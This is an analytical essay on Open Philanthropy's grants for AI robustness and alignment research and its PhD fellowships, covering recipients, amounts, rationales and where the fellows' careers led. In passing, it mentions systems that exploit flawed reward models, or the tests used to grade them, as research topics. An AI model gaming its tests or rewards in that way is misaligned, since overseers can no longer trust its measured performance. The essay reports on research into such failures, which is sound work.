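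Open Philanthropy then recommended the full grant, hoping for technical progress, new researchers and a more established field. Liang planned to start with some of four topics. The first two were robustness against adversarial attacks and verifying that developers have implemented machine learning systems correctly. The third was "knowing what you don't know", which means making a model accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If such a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. The fourth was letting people describe goals and rewards to a system through dialogue in a language such as English, rather than as a mathematical formula.

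Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on this agenda, working with about three graduate students. He thought experiments could check progress on the four topics. He also thought the principles behind that progress were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to check. He expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliability related to those risks, which might draw in more researchers.

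The grant did not bind Liang to a fixed agenda. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most promising, but attributed this to differing intuitions and thought it might come to agree with him. Liang had already changed Dewey's mind about one line of research. Open Philanthropy preferred to leave Liang's options open and keep discussing the disagreement, with detailed updates about every six months and informal conversations as often as once a month.

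Open Philanthropy also announced how it would decide whether to renew the grant. It would have its advisers assess the work so far, and would consider Liang's plans and how well his group had brought students into the field. It thought the most likely reason to stop would be Liang deciding that alignment research did not suit him or his students.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* dates the award to 2021. The funder again hoped to speed up technical progress and train younger researchers. Its announcement gives no results for the tests it had set in 2017. The renewal suggests that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was satisfied with the findings, the students or both.

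The award to Levine and Dragan had almost the same design. Each professor would give about 20% of their time, four graduate students would help, and the team could change its focus along the way. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* also lists nearly the same goals, explicitly including encouraging "top researchers" to work on alignment. Levine and Dragan planned to study robots that behave badly because their objective rewards the wrong behavior, a subject closer to alignment than most robustness research is.

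Boneh's award was smaller and had a simpler rationale. Open Philanthropy considered Tramèr a very strong doctoral student who was already doing excellent work on machine learning security, and it expected excellent work of that kind to be very important for AI safety. It also thought that more money for relevant areas would generally move the field in a good direction, so it regarded the gift as "a small nudge". None of these reasons depended on Boneh or Tramèr changing what they were doing.

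Steinhardt already cared about alignment and had advised Open Philanthropy on AI safety. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates his grant to December 2019. The money was for students, whom Open Philanthropy expected to work on robustness, value learning (teaching AI systems what people care about) and combining the preferences of different people. If the grant helped build the field, it did so by allowing Steinhardt to train more people. The grants to Liang and to Levine and Dragan were also meant to draw established professors further into the subject.

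### Why machine learning security?

Open Philanthropy's technical reason for the gift to Boneh was that security research examines how trained models perform in the worst case. It considered this promising for ensuring that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. It gave a similar reason for reimbursing Steinhardt and three collaborators for $2,351 of technology costs. They were studying robustness to attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen.

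The link between worst cases and generalisation is easiest to see with a threat model. Let S be the set of all inputs that the threat model allows, and let L(x) be the loss on input x. Let Q be any pattern in which inputs from S might turn up in the future. An average can't be larger than the largest value that goes into it, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[L(x)] \;\le\; \max_{x\in S} L(x).$$

If researchers can prove that the right-hand side is small, the model will do well on average no matter how chance or an attacker chooses the inputs from S, so researchers do not have to predict Q.

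A model that does well in ordinary testing can still fail often when conditions change. Suppose a model fails in one test case out of 10,000, always in the same rare kind of situation. If that situation becomes 1,000 times as common, the model will fail about one time in ten. Funders who expected AI to transform the world had particular reason to worry about such changes. Dewey listed reliability as one of his two priorities for technical research because developers train AI systems on a small part of what the systems will eventually encounter. His other priority was reward learning, in which a system works out what people want by interacting with them.

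A second argument came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose ideas Dewey praised in his talk. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, Christiano thought that every alignment problem was also a security problem, and vice versa. An AI system in the real world has to keep working when people try to subvert it. If a serious failure could arise naturally, an attacker will probably cause it on purpose first. Security researchers might therefore find alignment failures early, while the systems are still weak.

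Both arguments depend on how well the threat model matches the danger and how well the loss measures what people want. The inequality covers only inputs in S. Researchers usually capped the size of the changes, so S often held only near-copies of known pictures. A set built that way from daytime photographs of a road would leave out a night-time one. At a 2019 workshop, Ian Goodfellow urged researchers to consider threat models beyond small changes to existing inputs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019).

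Dewey seems to have understood these limits. He showed his audience a picture of a panda altered to fool an image classifier, and called it a simple example of misalignment, since the designers wanted the network to classify pictures as people do and it didn't. But he added that this kind of fragility was only part of the problem. He also described adversarial examples as a "really hot topic" in machine learning, and such topics attract researchers and money without help from safety funders. This makes the neglectedness argument harder to apply to robustness. Karnofsky had argued that catastrophic risk was neglected, but the study of adversarial examples was neglected only to the extent that few people were connecting it to that risk.

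### Results and people

Karnofsky argued that the research would help make advanced AI safer and that the grants would increase the number or standing of people working on the problem. Either claim could be true without the other. Keeping them separate matters because otherwise a funder could always excuse disappointing research by pointing to the people, or the reverse.

The claim about results would look weak if defences developed on small image classifiers turned out to be useless for later systems, if robustness improved by itself as models became more capable, or if companies would have solved the problem anyway for commercial reasons. Karnofsky raised a version of this last possibility when he wrote that AI laboratories might pursue all the relevant research and make Open Philanthropy's efforts superfluous.

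Some later evidence suggests that robustness requires dedicated work. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that attackers could still exploit superhuman game-playing systems and large language models, though safety researchers had often assumed that robustness would be solved without such work. The essay argues that this weakness would defeat many alignment proposals. For example, developers might train a system to get high ratings from a second model that stands in for human judgement. If the second model misjudges some cases, a capable system may find them, as an attacker would.

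In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy leaders Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen still list robustness among the safeguards they find valuable, as a way to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities.

This evidence shows that the problem was important, but not that the early research helped to solve it. If models remain easy to attack after years of work, that work may have achieved little. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, presented the history of his field to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. Better evidence that the research helped would be a method or finding from the funded groups that developers later used to make advanced systems safer.

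The claim about people would be hard to defend if the funded students mostly went on to work unrelated to safety, if the professors dropped the subject when the funding ended, or if the same people would have taken it up without a grant. A fair test would compare the funded students with similar students in the same laboratories who had other funding.

Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because so few students were involved. The grants to Liang and to Levine and Dragan together covered about seven students at a time. If two of the seven became alignment researchers, that could be chance, or it could be a great success if one of them did exceptional work. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a funder takes risks in the hope that a few large successes will justify the rest, so one failed grant is little evidence about whether the strategy works. But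 the funder also needs to decide in advance what would count as a success, or almost any set of outcomes could seem consistent with the plan.

Dewey wanted to track the field's growth, which raises a similar problem because the result depends on who counts as a member. If everyone who has written a paper on adversarial examples counts as a safety researcher, the field grew rapidly for reasons that had little to do with philanthropy. A count limited to people who work directly on alignment might leave out a professor who gives 20% of their research time to a related topic.

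The two claims also partly depend on each other. If robustness research has little bearing on alignment, training someone in it helps only if they later move to something more relevant. They might move, since they would have useful skills and know people who worry about AI risk. But they might equally stay in the field where they have expertise, a reputation and publications.

### Would they reach the core problems?

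In a 2018 message that appears in *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how this could go wrong. He worried that people who cared about AI safety and took jobs in general AI research would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then fill up with people who were "concerned about safety" but did little about it, which would give everyone else a false sense of security.

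Critch compared them to environmentalists who study the roots of an obscure tree and tell themselves that they are working on climate change. When he asked such people how their research would help, they either gave him a long chain of maybes or said only that it felt relevant somehow. He did not object to society funding such research as long as nobody mistook it for work on climate change. He preferred researchers who started with the outcome they wanted and worked backwards to what it would require.

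His advice was about careers and did not mention Open Philanthropy's grants, but the same pressure could affect a professor who receives money for AI safety. The essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates how much academics outside effective altruism contribute to the subject. One reader of the essay thought that alignment probably requires "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of the core problems. Still, the reader gave the essay's more favourable estimate perhaps a 30% chance of being roughly right.

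Open Philanthropy's own statements contain a partial reply. Its staff planned to keep talking to grantees about which problems mattered, and they saw a loss of interest in alignment as a likely reason to end Liang's support. Dewey also reported some early success at a workshop, where current and potential grantees explored ideas close to their earlier work but from an angle he thought more useful for alignment. On this view, researchers start with adjacent work, and regular contact with safety researchers gradually moves them closer to the central problems. However, Dewey was judging his own programme soon after it began, and people at a funder's workshop have good reason to talk about what interests the funder.

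Berger and Oehlsen later gave a different defence. They wrote that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome in the early years, so Open Philanthropy gave its grantees a lot of freedom. Many grantees disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which the funder saw as "a feature of our approach, not a bug". If nobody knows which problems are central, it makes sense to support capable people with different ideas. Critch's objection is weaker in that situation, because he assumes that someone can tell relevant work from irrelevant work. But this uncertainty also makes it easier for researchers to believe that their existing work is relevant.

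How well the reply works depends on the grant. Levine and Dragan chose a problem that was close to alignment from the beginning. Liang's topics were further away, but he had agreed to regular discussions and faced a review before any renewal. Boneh and Tramèr received a gift for work they were already doing, and Open Philanthropy announced no plan to steer it. That gift made sense only if machine learning security was itself valuable for safety, or if supporting it would bring other researchers closer to the problems that worried the funder.

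## Which robustness laboratories did Open Philanthropy fund in 2021?

Between January and October 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended twelve grants for robustness research at eight universities. The grants totaled $5,374,413, nearly four times what the Future of Life Institute gave its nine reliability projects in 2015. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT received about 27% of the money. Open Philanthropy gave the same short reason for almost every grant, that the research was "a means to improve AI safety", which makes it hard to tell what the funder expected the money to change.

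### The twelve grants

The career stages below follow Open Philanthropy's own wording. A dash means that the month is unconfirmed.

| Recipient | University | Award | Month in 2021 | Career stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | By June | Professor |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | October | Early-career |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | — | Early-career |
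| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | — | Early-career |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | — | Early-career |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | — | Professor |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | — | Professor |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | — | Professor |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August | Early-career |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | — | Professor |
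| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January | Early-career |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August | Postdoctoral |

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* gives the dates of Xie's and Schmidt's grants, and its *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* gives the date of Jia's. Open Philanthropy confirmed the month of Raghunathan's grant when it later funded her again. Mądry's grant can't be later than June, because Open Philanthropy (2021) included it in a newsletter about its announcements from April to June.

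Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) probably decided on some of these grants before 2021, because *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among its highlights of 2020. The total is also slightly uncertain, because Open Philanthropy changed the amount of Raghunathan's grant in July 2023.

Seven of the twelve awards were between $300,000 and $331,000, and $330,000 is exactly $100,000 a year for three years plus the 10% that Open Philanthropy allowed universities for overhead. Mądry's $1,430,000 is likewise $1.3 million plus 10%. These similar, round amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy had a standard award in mind and did not calculate each project's needs separately. Wagner, a senior professor, got almost exactly as much as Tsipras, who finished his doctorate that year. The standard award could support about two students, enough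 to enlarge an established laboratory but not to transform it. Mądry's award, about $477,000 a year, was larger than Liang's 2017 grant.

The six grants that Open Philanthropy described as early-career add up to $2,566,584, or 48% of the total. A field-building argument is easiest to make for these grants, since a young researcher has more years of work ahead and may be more willing to change direction. But the recipients were in quite different positions. Tsipras and Santurkar were moving to Stanford from doctoral work at MIT. Brendel had completed his doctorate in 2014 and had led a team since 2018, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He had also become an Emmy Noether group leader in 2020, so the German Research Foundation, a public funder, was already funding his work on robust machine learning when he received Open Philanthropy's grant.

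Robustness was a modest part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk. In January 2021, Good Ventures recorded an award of $11,955,246 to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, more than twice the total of the twelve robustness grants.

Around the same time, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which is not part of a university. Gary McGraw led its work, which included classifying known attacks on machine learning and looking for security risks in the design of whole systems. Good Ventures also lists $3,000 in April 2021 for a workshop on security and safety at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference.

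### What the recipients were known for

All twelve had published on robustness or closely related problems before 2021, so the grants could not have drawn them into robustness research, though they might have expanded that work or directed it toward AI safety.

Mądry was best known for the 2017 paper on adversarial training, but he first made his name in the theory of algorithms. According to MIT News, his doctoral dissertation solved several long-standing problems about graphs. He turned to adversarial examples after joining the MIT faculty. He was the kind of respected academic Karnofsky had hoped to involve.

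Schmidt and Tsipras were two of Mądry's four co-authors on the 2017 paper. Schmidt had since helped build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. He and his colleagues found that classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. Tsipras was the lead author of a paper arguing that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Santurkar, who also came from Mądry's laboratory, had built tests of whether a classifier recognises varieties of an object missing from its training data, such as new breeds of dog. In a 2019 paper, Mądry, Tsipras, Santurkar and others argued that adversarial examples work because networks rely on patterns that do help predict the label but that people don't notice.

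Wagner and Song came from computer security. Wagner had worked with Nicholas Carlini on the attacks that defeated Li and Li's detector and similar ones. Song and her colleagues had put stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. She had also won a MacArthur Fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*.

Kolter and Raghunathan were known for certified defences. Kolter had helped to develop randomised smoothing, in which a model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This method made certificates practical for much larger networks. Raghunathan was lead author on the 2018 paper on certifying networks with one hidden layer. Hein had also worked on guarantees, but by 2021 he was probably better known for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. He and Francesco Croce had run it against more than 50 published models,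 and nearly all were less robust than their developers had reported.

The other three studied different kinds of failure. Jia had shown with Percy Liang that adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage could make a reading-comprehension system answer incorrectly. Xie had found a way to train a classifier with adversarial examples that made it more accurate on ordinary photographs. Cyber Valley's *Wieland Brendel new research group leader* describes Brendel's work on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a statistical pattern that happens to solve the task and never learns the underlying causes.

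The twelve worked on attacks, defences, proofs, language and distribution shift. Spreading money this way made sense for a funder that did not know which approach would succeed. The recipients' professional connections were less varied. Mądry, Schmidt, Tsipras and Santurkar received $2,821,584 between them, or 53% of the total. Jia and Raghunathan had both been doctoral students of Liang, whom Open Philanthropy had funded since 2017. These connections might only reflect that two excellent groups had trained many of the best young people in a small field. Open Philanthropy might also have found candidates through researchers it already knew, and so could have missed equally good people elsewhere. It did not announce whom else it had considered.

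### Who investigated the grants

At Open Philanthropy, a grant investigator looks into a possible grant and makes the case for it. Catherine Olsson investigated at least eight of the twelve. She and Daniel Dewey handled the grants to Mądry, Wagner, Song and Hein, as well as the one to the Berryville Institute. She worked with Nick Beckstead on the grants to Brendel and Xie, and alone on those to Kolter and Tsipras. Open Philanthropy did not name an investigator for Schmidt's or Raghunathan's grant.

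The team was small. According to *New roles on my team*, a later recruitment post, Dewey ran the programme at first, Olsson joined by around 2019, and Beckstead was managing them both by about 2020 or 2021. *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, reports that Olsson had worked as a research software engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI. In the profile, she said to imagine AI systems powerful enough to serve as virtual office staff, which companies might put in charge of important business or policy processes.

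In March 2019, nearly two years before the first of these grants, Olsson posted *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, the closest she came to publicly explaining why adversarial examples matter. She distinguished problems that researchers can't yet solve from dangers that people face in practice. She thought machine learning experts usually understood the difference, but journalists and policy people often missed it. Even if few real attackers would bother with imperceptible changes, it might still be worth finding out why such changes work, because the answer could explain how networks go wrong in general.

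Olsson compared this with agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies idealised reasoning agents. She observed that researchers in both fields ran into similar confusion when they tried to explain why their work was important. A funder choosing among laboratories needs to know which approaches to adversarial examples would produce valuable insights and which are dead ends. Olsson said that much more could be written about this, but she left it for another time.

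Some readers doubted that researchers saw their work the way Olsson did. One commented on *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* that many papers introduced new kinds of adversarial example without explaining what research problem they would help to solve. The reader suggested that researchers might describe practical dangers only because they thought they had to do so to get published. In another comment, a reader accepted that optimising for an imperfect measurement was a problem, but saw no clear link between that problem and tiny changes to images "beyond general handwaving about the deficiencies of machine learning". This is a reasonable objection to a general defence of the field, but it applies less to grants such as Schmidt's, since he had studied failures that involve no attacker.

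### What the published reasons leave out

Open Philanthropy publicly justified its largest robustness grant of the year in one clause, writing that the $1,430,000 would support Mądry's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". It added only that the grant fell within its focus area of risks from advanced AI. It used nearly the same words for its other robustness grants, but wrote "robustness" without "adversarial" for Brendel, and for Jia added "out-of-distribution generalization", which means coping with distribution shift. The annual review and the newsletter repeated the phrase without expanding on it.

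In 2017, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had published its goals, reservations and follow-up plans for Liang's grant. It also gave fuller reasons for some other awards in 2021. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* reports that it chose doctoral students from 397 applicants, and that one criterion was an interest in making the long-term effects of AI "a central focus of their research". It announced no such test for the twelve robustness researchers. Even for the Berryville grant, Open Philanthropy said it hoped to advance the field of machine learning security.

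Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons to write so little. It had published the general case for funding AI safety in 2016, and twelve long explanations would have taken a small team a lot of time. University staff also reviewed most of the announcements before publication, and a funder might not want to list its doubts about a professor in a text the professor's employer would check. The investigators did not write the announcements, so their reasoning may have been much fuller. But the size of the awards doesn't explain the difference, because Mądry's was larger than Liang's.

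The phrase has at least two meanings. It could mean that the researchers had agreed to choose problems for their relevance to AI safety, or that Open Philanthropy believed ordinary robustness research would make AI safer whatever the researchers thought about the subject. A professor who carried on exactly as before would have fulfilled the grant's purpose under the second reading but not the first.

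This makes the grants hard to evaluate. Suppose Mądry's group had used the money to produce several important papers on image classifiers, but none of its students had gone on to work on alignment. By the standards Open Philanthropy set for Liang, the grant would have succeeded at research and failed at recruitment. But an outsider can't tell whether recruitment was a goal of Mądry's grant. An outsider also can't tell whether Open Philanthropy asked the twelve what they would do without its money, which matters particularly for established professors who could also apply to government agencies and companies.

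## Did the PhD fellowships produce alignment researchers?

Open Philanthropy chose about 40 doctoral students for its AI fellowship between 2018 and 2022, and the Future of Life Institute has run a similar scheme since 2021. Several fellows became prominent alignment researchers, but none of the seven students in Open Philanthropy's first class seems to have made alignment their main work. It is also hard to credit the fellowships with the successes, because both funders looked for students already interested in the subject.

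### What Open Philanthropy offered

The Open Phil AI Fellowship let PhD students choose their own topics within AI and change them as they saw fit. When a lab head wins a grant, the lab head usually decides which students to support and has a say in what they study. Each year, a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. The funding lasted until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, and Open Philanthropy could then renew it. Open Philanthropy set no rules about internships, made no claim on fellows' inventions, and promised to try to support any fellow who wanted to continue their research outside a university.

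This freedom is probably the main way the fellowship could have changed anyone's research. A student paid from a professor's grant generally has to work on something the grant covers. A fellow could choose a safety problem the professor had no money for, but was equally free to drop safety altogether.

Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy read the statements, with help from outside machine learning researchers. They thought a student's motivations and reasoning could be more informative than their immediate plans. An applicant could propose research that Open Philanthropy considered directly valuable, or show careful thinking about how their research related to risks from AI. This is a sensible way to choose people at the start of long careers, but it makes a fellow's first few papers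 a poor measure of whether Open Philanthropy chose well.

Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community. Its 2018 announcement, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, described plans for gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers. The announcements for the next three classes repeated the plan, but the 2022 announcement left it out.

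### The five classes

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not announced | $1,840,000 |

The total is about $8.7 million, roughly 60% more than Open Philanthropy gave in its twelve robustness grants of 2021. All these amounts are estimates, because tuition and exchange rates can change over five years.

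The number of fellows in 2021 is unclear. Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1,300,000. Open Philanthropy now gives the lower figures in the table but still lists five names, and doesn't explain the difference. One student may have declined or given up the award. The counts of research interests below include all five, for a total of 41 students.

Competition for the fellowships grew quickly. About one applicant in 24 succeeded in the first two years, one in 38 in 2020, and one in 80 in 2021. More students may have become interested in AI's long-term effects, but a generous fellowship with few conditions would also attract people who mainly needed the money.

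### From AI's impacts to catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy listed the same four criteria for applicants in all five announcements: a strong academic record, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and a desire to focus their research on AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts". Bergal (2021) used almost the same words in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which advertised the scheme to a mailing list for women in machine learning.

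In the final version of the programme's own page, Open Philanthropy used a narrower description. It asked for an interest in research that makes advanced AI less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk, and for "a compelling case" that the student's future work would reduce that risk. Both descriptions were probably in use for a while, since the 2022 announcement still had the older one.

Some early fellows met the older criterion because they cared about AI's large-scale impacts, though they did not mention risk. Jared Quincy Davis, in the 2021 class, worked on applying machine learning to complex physical systems, motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress. Pratyusha Kalluri, in the 2019 class, hoped that her work on reasoning inside machine learning models would help bring about a "more radical and equitable AI future". It would be unfair to count such fellows as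 failures if they never worked on alignment, because Open Philanthropy had not made that a condition.

Open Philanthropy later paused the fellowship "until further notice", and the 2022 class was the last. The closest thing to a successor is Open Philanthropy's early-career funding for people who want to improve the long-term future, which can also pay for graduate study. That programme ran alongside the fellowship, and Open Philanthropy automatically considered fellowship applicants for it.

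### The Future of Life Institute's fellowships

The Future of Life Institute named its scheme after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The terms in the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* are close to Open Philanthropy's: five years of tuition and fees, $10,000 for research costs, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. The institute also pays shortlisted students' application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

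The institute's fellowship is for people who plan to do a PhD on AI existential safety and for current students who would not otherwise have funding to work on it. The condition for current students directly tests whether the fellowship would make a difference, though the institute has to rely largely on what applicants tell it. Open Philanthropy had no such condition and encouraged students with other funding to apply.

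The institute also limits its support to research that helps reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. Verification of machine learning systems qualifies to the extent that it helps researchers analyse whether a system could cause such a catastrophe under conditions unlike those of its training. Preventing self-driving cars from crashing qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. A student who wanted to defend image classifiers against small changes in pixels would therefore have to explain how the work would eventually matter for far more powerful systems.

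The scheme has stayed small. The institute lists 17 doctoral fellows, with eight in the first class, 2022, and two or three in each class since. An earlier version of the list put Yawen Duan in the 2023 class at Cambridge, but he is now listed in the 2026 class at Oxford. The institute also funds postdoctoral researchers in the same three countries for three years, at $80,000 a year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the first was Nisan Stiennon, who studied agent foundations at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley.

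Five students belong to both schemes: Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein. Open Philanthropy and the institute each paid half the cost of their fellowships in 2022, which partly explains why Open Philanthropy spent less per fellow that year. Adding the two lists together would count these five twice.

The Future of Life Institute has now paused its scheme as well. It announced in *Fellowships* that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme, and it gave no date for a decision.

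### What the fellows worked on when they were selected

Open Philanthropy's announcements include a short biography of each fellow. In the table below, a student counts under robustness if the biography lists as a research interest robust, reliable or safe behaviour under attack or in new or uncertain conditions, and under alignment if it mentions aligning AI with human values, preferences or intentions. Some students count under both.

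| Class | Students listed | Robustness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 41 | 15 | 9 |

Only four of the 15 robustness biographies mention attackers. Aditi Raghunathan (2018), then Liang's student, wanted to make machine learning provably reliable "in the presence of adversaries". Adam Gleave (2022) had shown that a program trained to make its opponent fail could succeed while seeming to behave at random. Cassidy Laidlaw (2022) studied attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen, and Maksym Andriushchenko (2022) had helped build RobustBench, a standard test of robustness.

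The others mostly had broader interests in reliability. Open Philanthropy described Andrew Ilyas (2019) as interested in "robust and reliable learning systems", although he also led the 2019 paper with Mądry on why adversarial examples work. Dan Hendrycks (2020) studied distribution shift and, according to Open Philanthropy, was also creating tasks to measure how well models align with human values.

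Alignment appears in three of the 30 biographies from the first four classes, then in six of the 11 from 2022. The partnership with the Future of Life Institute accounts for much of the increase. Four of the six students who mentioned alignment in 2022 were joint fellows, who also had to satisfy the institute's definition of existential safety. Of the six students Open Philanthropy funded alone that year, two mentioned it. The word had also become more common in machine learning by 2022, so some earlier students may have had similar interests and described them differently. Counting anyone who wanted AI to learn people's goals or values would add at least three students, one from each of the last three classes.

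### Where the first class ended up

The 2018 fellows have had the most time to settle into careers. The table sorts them by their main work, as they or their employers most recently described it. Work counts as "alignment or safety" only if its central subject is making AI do what people intend or preventing it from causing serious harm.

| Fellow | Most recent known work | Category |
|---|---|---|
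| Aditi Raghunathan | Professor at Carnegie Mellon, studying failures when conditions change | Robustness or reliability |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Research scientist at Bosch, studying safe exploration (as of 2024) | Robustness or reliability |
| Chris Maddison | Professor at Toronto, studying learning from scarce data | General machine learning |
| Michael Janner | Researcher at OpenAI, working on language models (as of 2025) | General machine learning |
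| Noam Brown | Researcher at OpenAI, working on reasoning and groups of AI agents | General machine learning |
| Ruth Fong | Lecturer at Princeton, studying how to explain AI models | General machine learning |
| Jon Gauthier | Postdoc at UC San Francisco, studying language and the brain | Other |

By this rule, none of the seven works on alignment or safety, two work on robustness or reliability, four on general machine learning, and one on something else.

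Raghunathan comes closest to being an alignment researcher. Schmidt Sciences describes her subject as the gap between how competent models appear and how reliable they are in practice. ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi* lists 2026 papers on how often language models exploit the tests used to grade them and on monitoring models after further training. A model that exploits its tests is pursuing the measured goal instead of the intended one, which is an alignment problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* reports that she won the fellowship, which is for leading young scientists. Open Philanthropy funded her again after her PhD, so it must have still seen some value in her work.

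Fong and Brown are also debatable cases. Princeton University's profile *Ruth Fong* describes research on understanding models after training and designing models that are easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy considered interpretability one of three broad areas of promising alignment research, but the profile presents it as part of computer vision and machine learning. Brown was known in 2018 for Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed him in *Noam Brown* about groups of AI agents, and about how anyone would know that models were aligned before letting them improve themselves, but discussing that question doesn't make it his main work. A generous count would include Raghunathan, Fong and Brown, or three of the seven.

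The remaining four are easier to classify. Bosch's *Our People* lists safe exploration, in which a system learns by trial and error without taking dangerous actions, among Berkenkamp's fields. Maddison wants to build AI for medicine and biology, where data are harder to find than text. Janner works on ChatGPT. Gauthier builds models of how people understand and produce language, and uses them to explain brain activity.

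Many of the fellows changed direction very little. In 2018 Raghunathan was already studying reliability, Berkenkamp safe learning for robots, Fong the internal workings of neural networks, and Gauthier how people acquire language. All four continued in the fields described in their 2018 biographies, though the fellowship may have influenced which problems they chose within those fields.

### The later classes

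The later classes include much clearer successes. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Ethan Perez (2020) worked on alignment at Anthropic. Collin Burns (2021) led research at OpenAI on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Gleave is chief executive of FAR AI, an alignment research nonprofit he co-founded, according to his Foresight Institute profile.

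Jin is now an assistant professor at Toronto. The Future of Life Institute lists 11 papers under her lab's AI safety work, including one on making language models harder to misuse and one on how further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Running a lab may matter more than any of the papers, because she can now train her own students.

Among other fellows in these classes, Aidan Gomez (2019) co-founded Cohere, which develops and sells language models, and Davis founded a cloud computing company. These examples show that the fellows' careers varied widely, but they aren't enough to work out what share took up alignment. Prominent fellows are the easiest to name, and the share depends just as much on those who finished their PhDs and took ordinary jobs.

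There is some evidence of the community the funders wanted. Three Buterin fellows at different universities, Stephen Casper, Chen and Anwar, co-wrote a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI systems on people's ratings. Two of them were also Open Philanthropy fellows. The three might have met without the fellowships, since alignment was a small field, but a shared programme would have made it easier.

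The two funders might not agree on which careers are successes. The Future of Life Institute believes that fellows do more harm than good, even on a safety team, if they work for a company that is racing to build superhuman AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation. Its examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Anyone who accepts a Buterin fellowship must agree to give half their pay to charity if they join such a company within two years of finishing. Perez did not have a Buterin fellowship, but by the same reasoning his move to Anthropic would be a loss rather than a success. Many of the best-paid alignment jobs are at these companies, so whether a fellowship that produces alignment researchers looks good or bad could depend on this judgement.

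### The selection problem

Suppose a complete count found that 40% of fellows became alignment researchers, compared with 10% of rejected applicants. The fellowship would appear to have raised the rate by 30 percentage points. But the funders deliberately chose people who were more likely to end up in the field. Let F be the rate among fellows, R the rate among rejected applicants, and F₀ the rate there would have been among the same fellows without the award. Then

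$$F - R = (F - F_0) + (F_0 - R).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the fellowship, and the second is the effect of choosing promising people. If 35% of the fellows would have become alignment researchers anyway, the fellowship added only 5 points and the other 25 came from selection. Nobody can observe F₀ directly, so counting fellows' careers more carefully would not separate the two effects.

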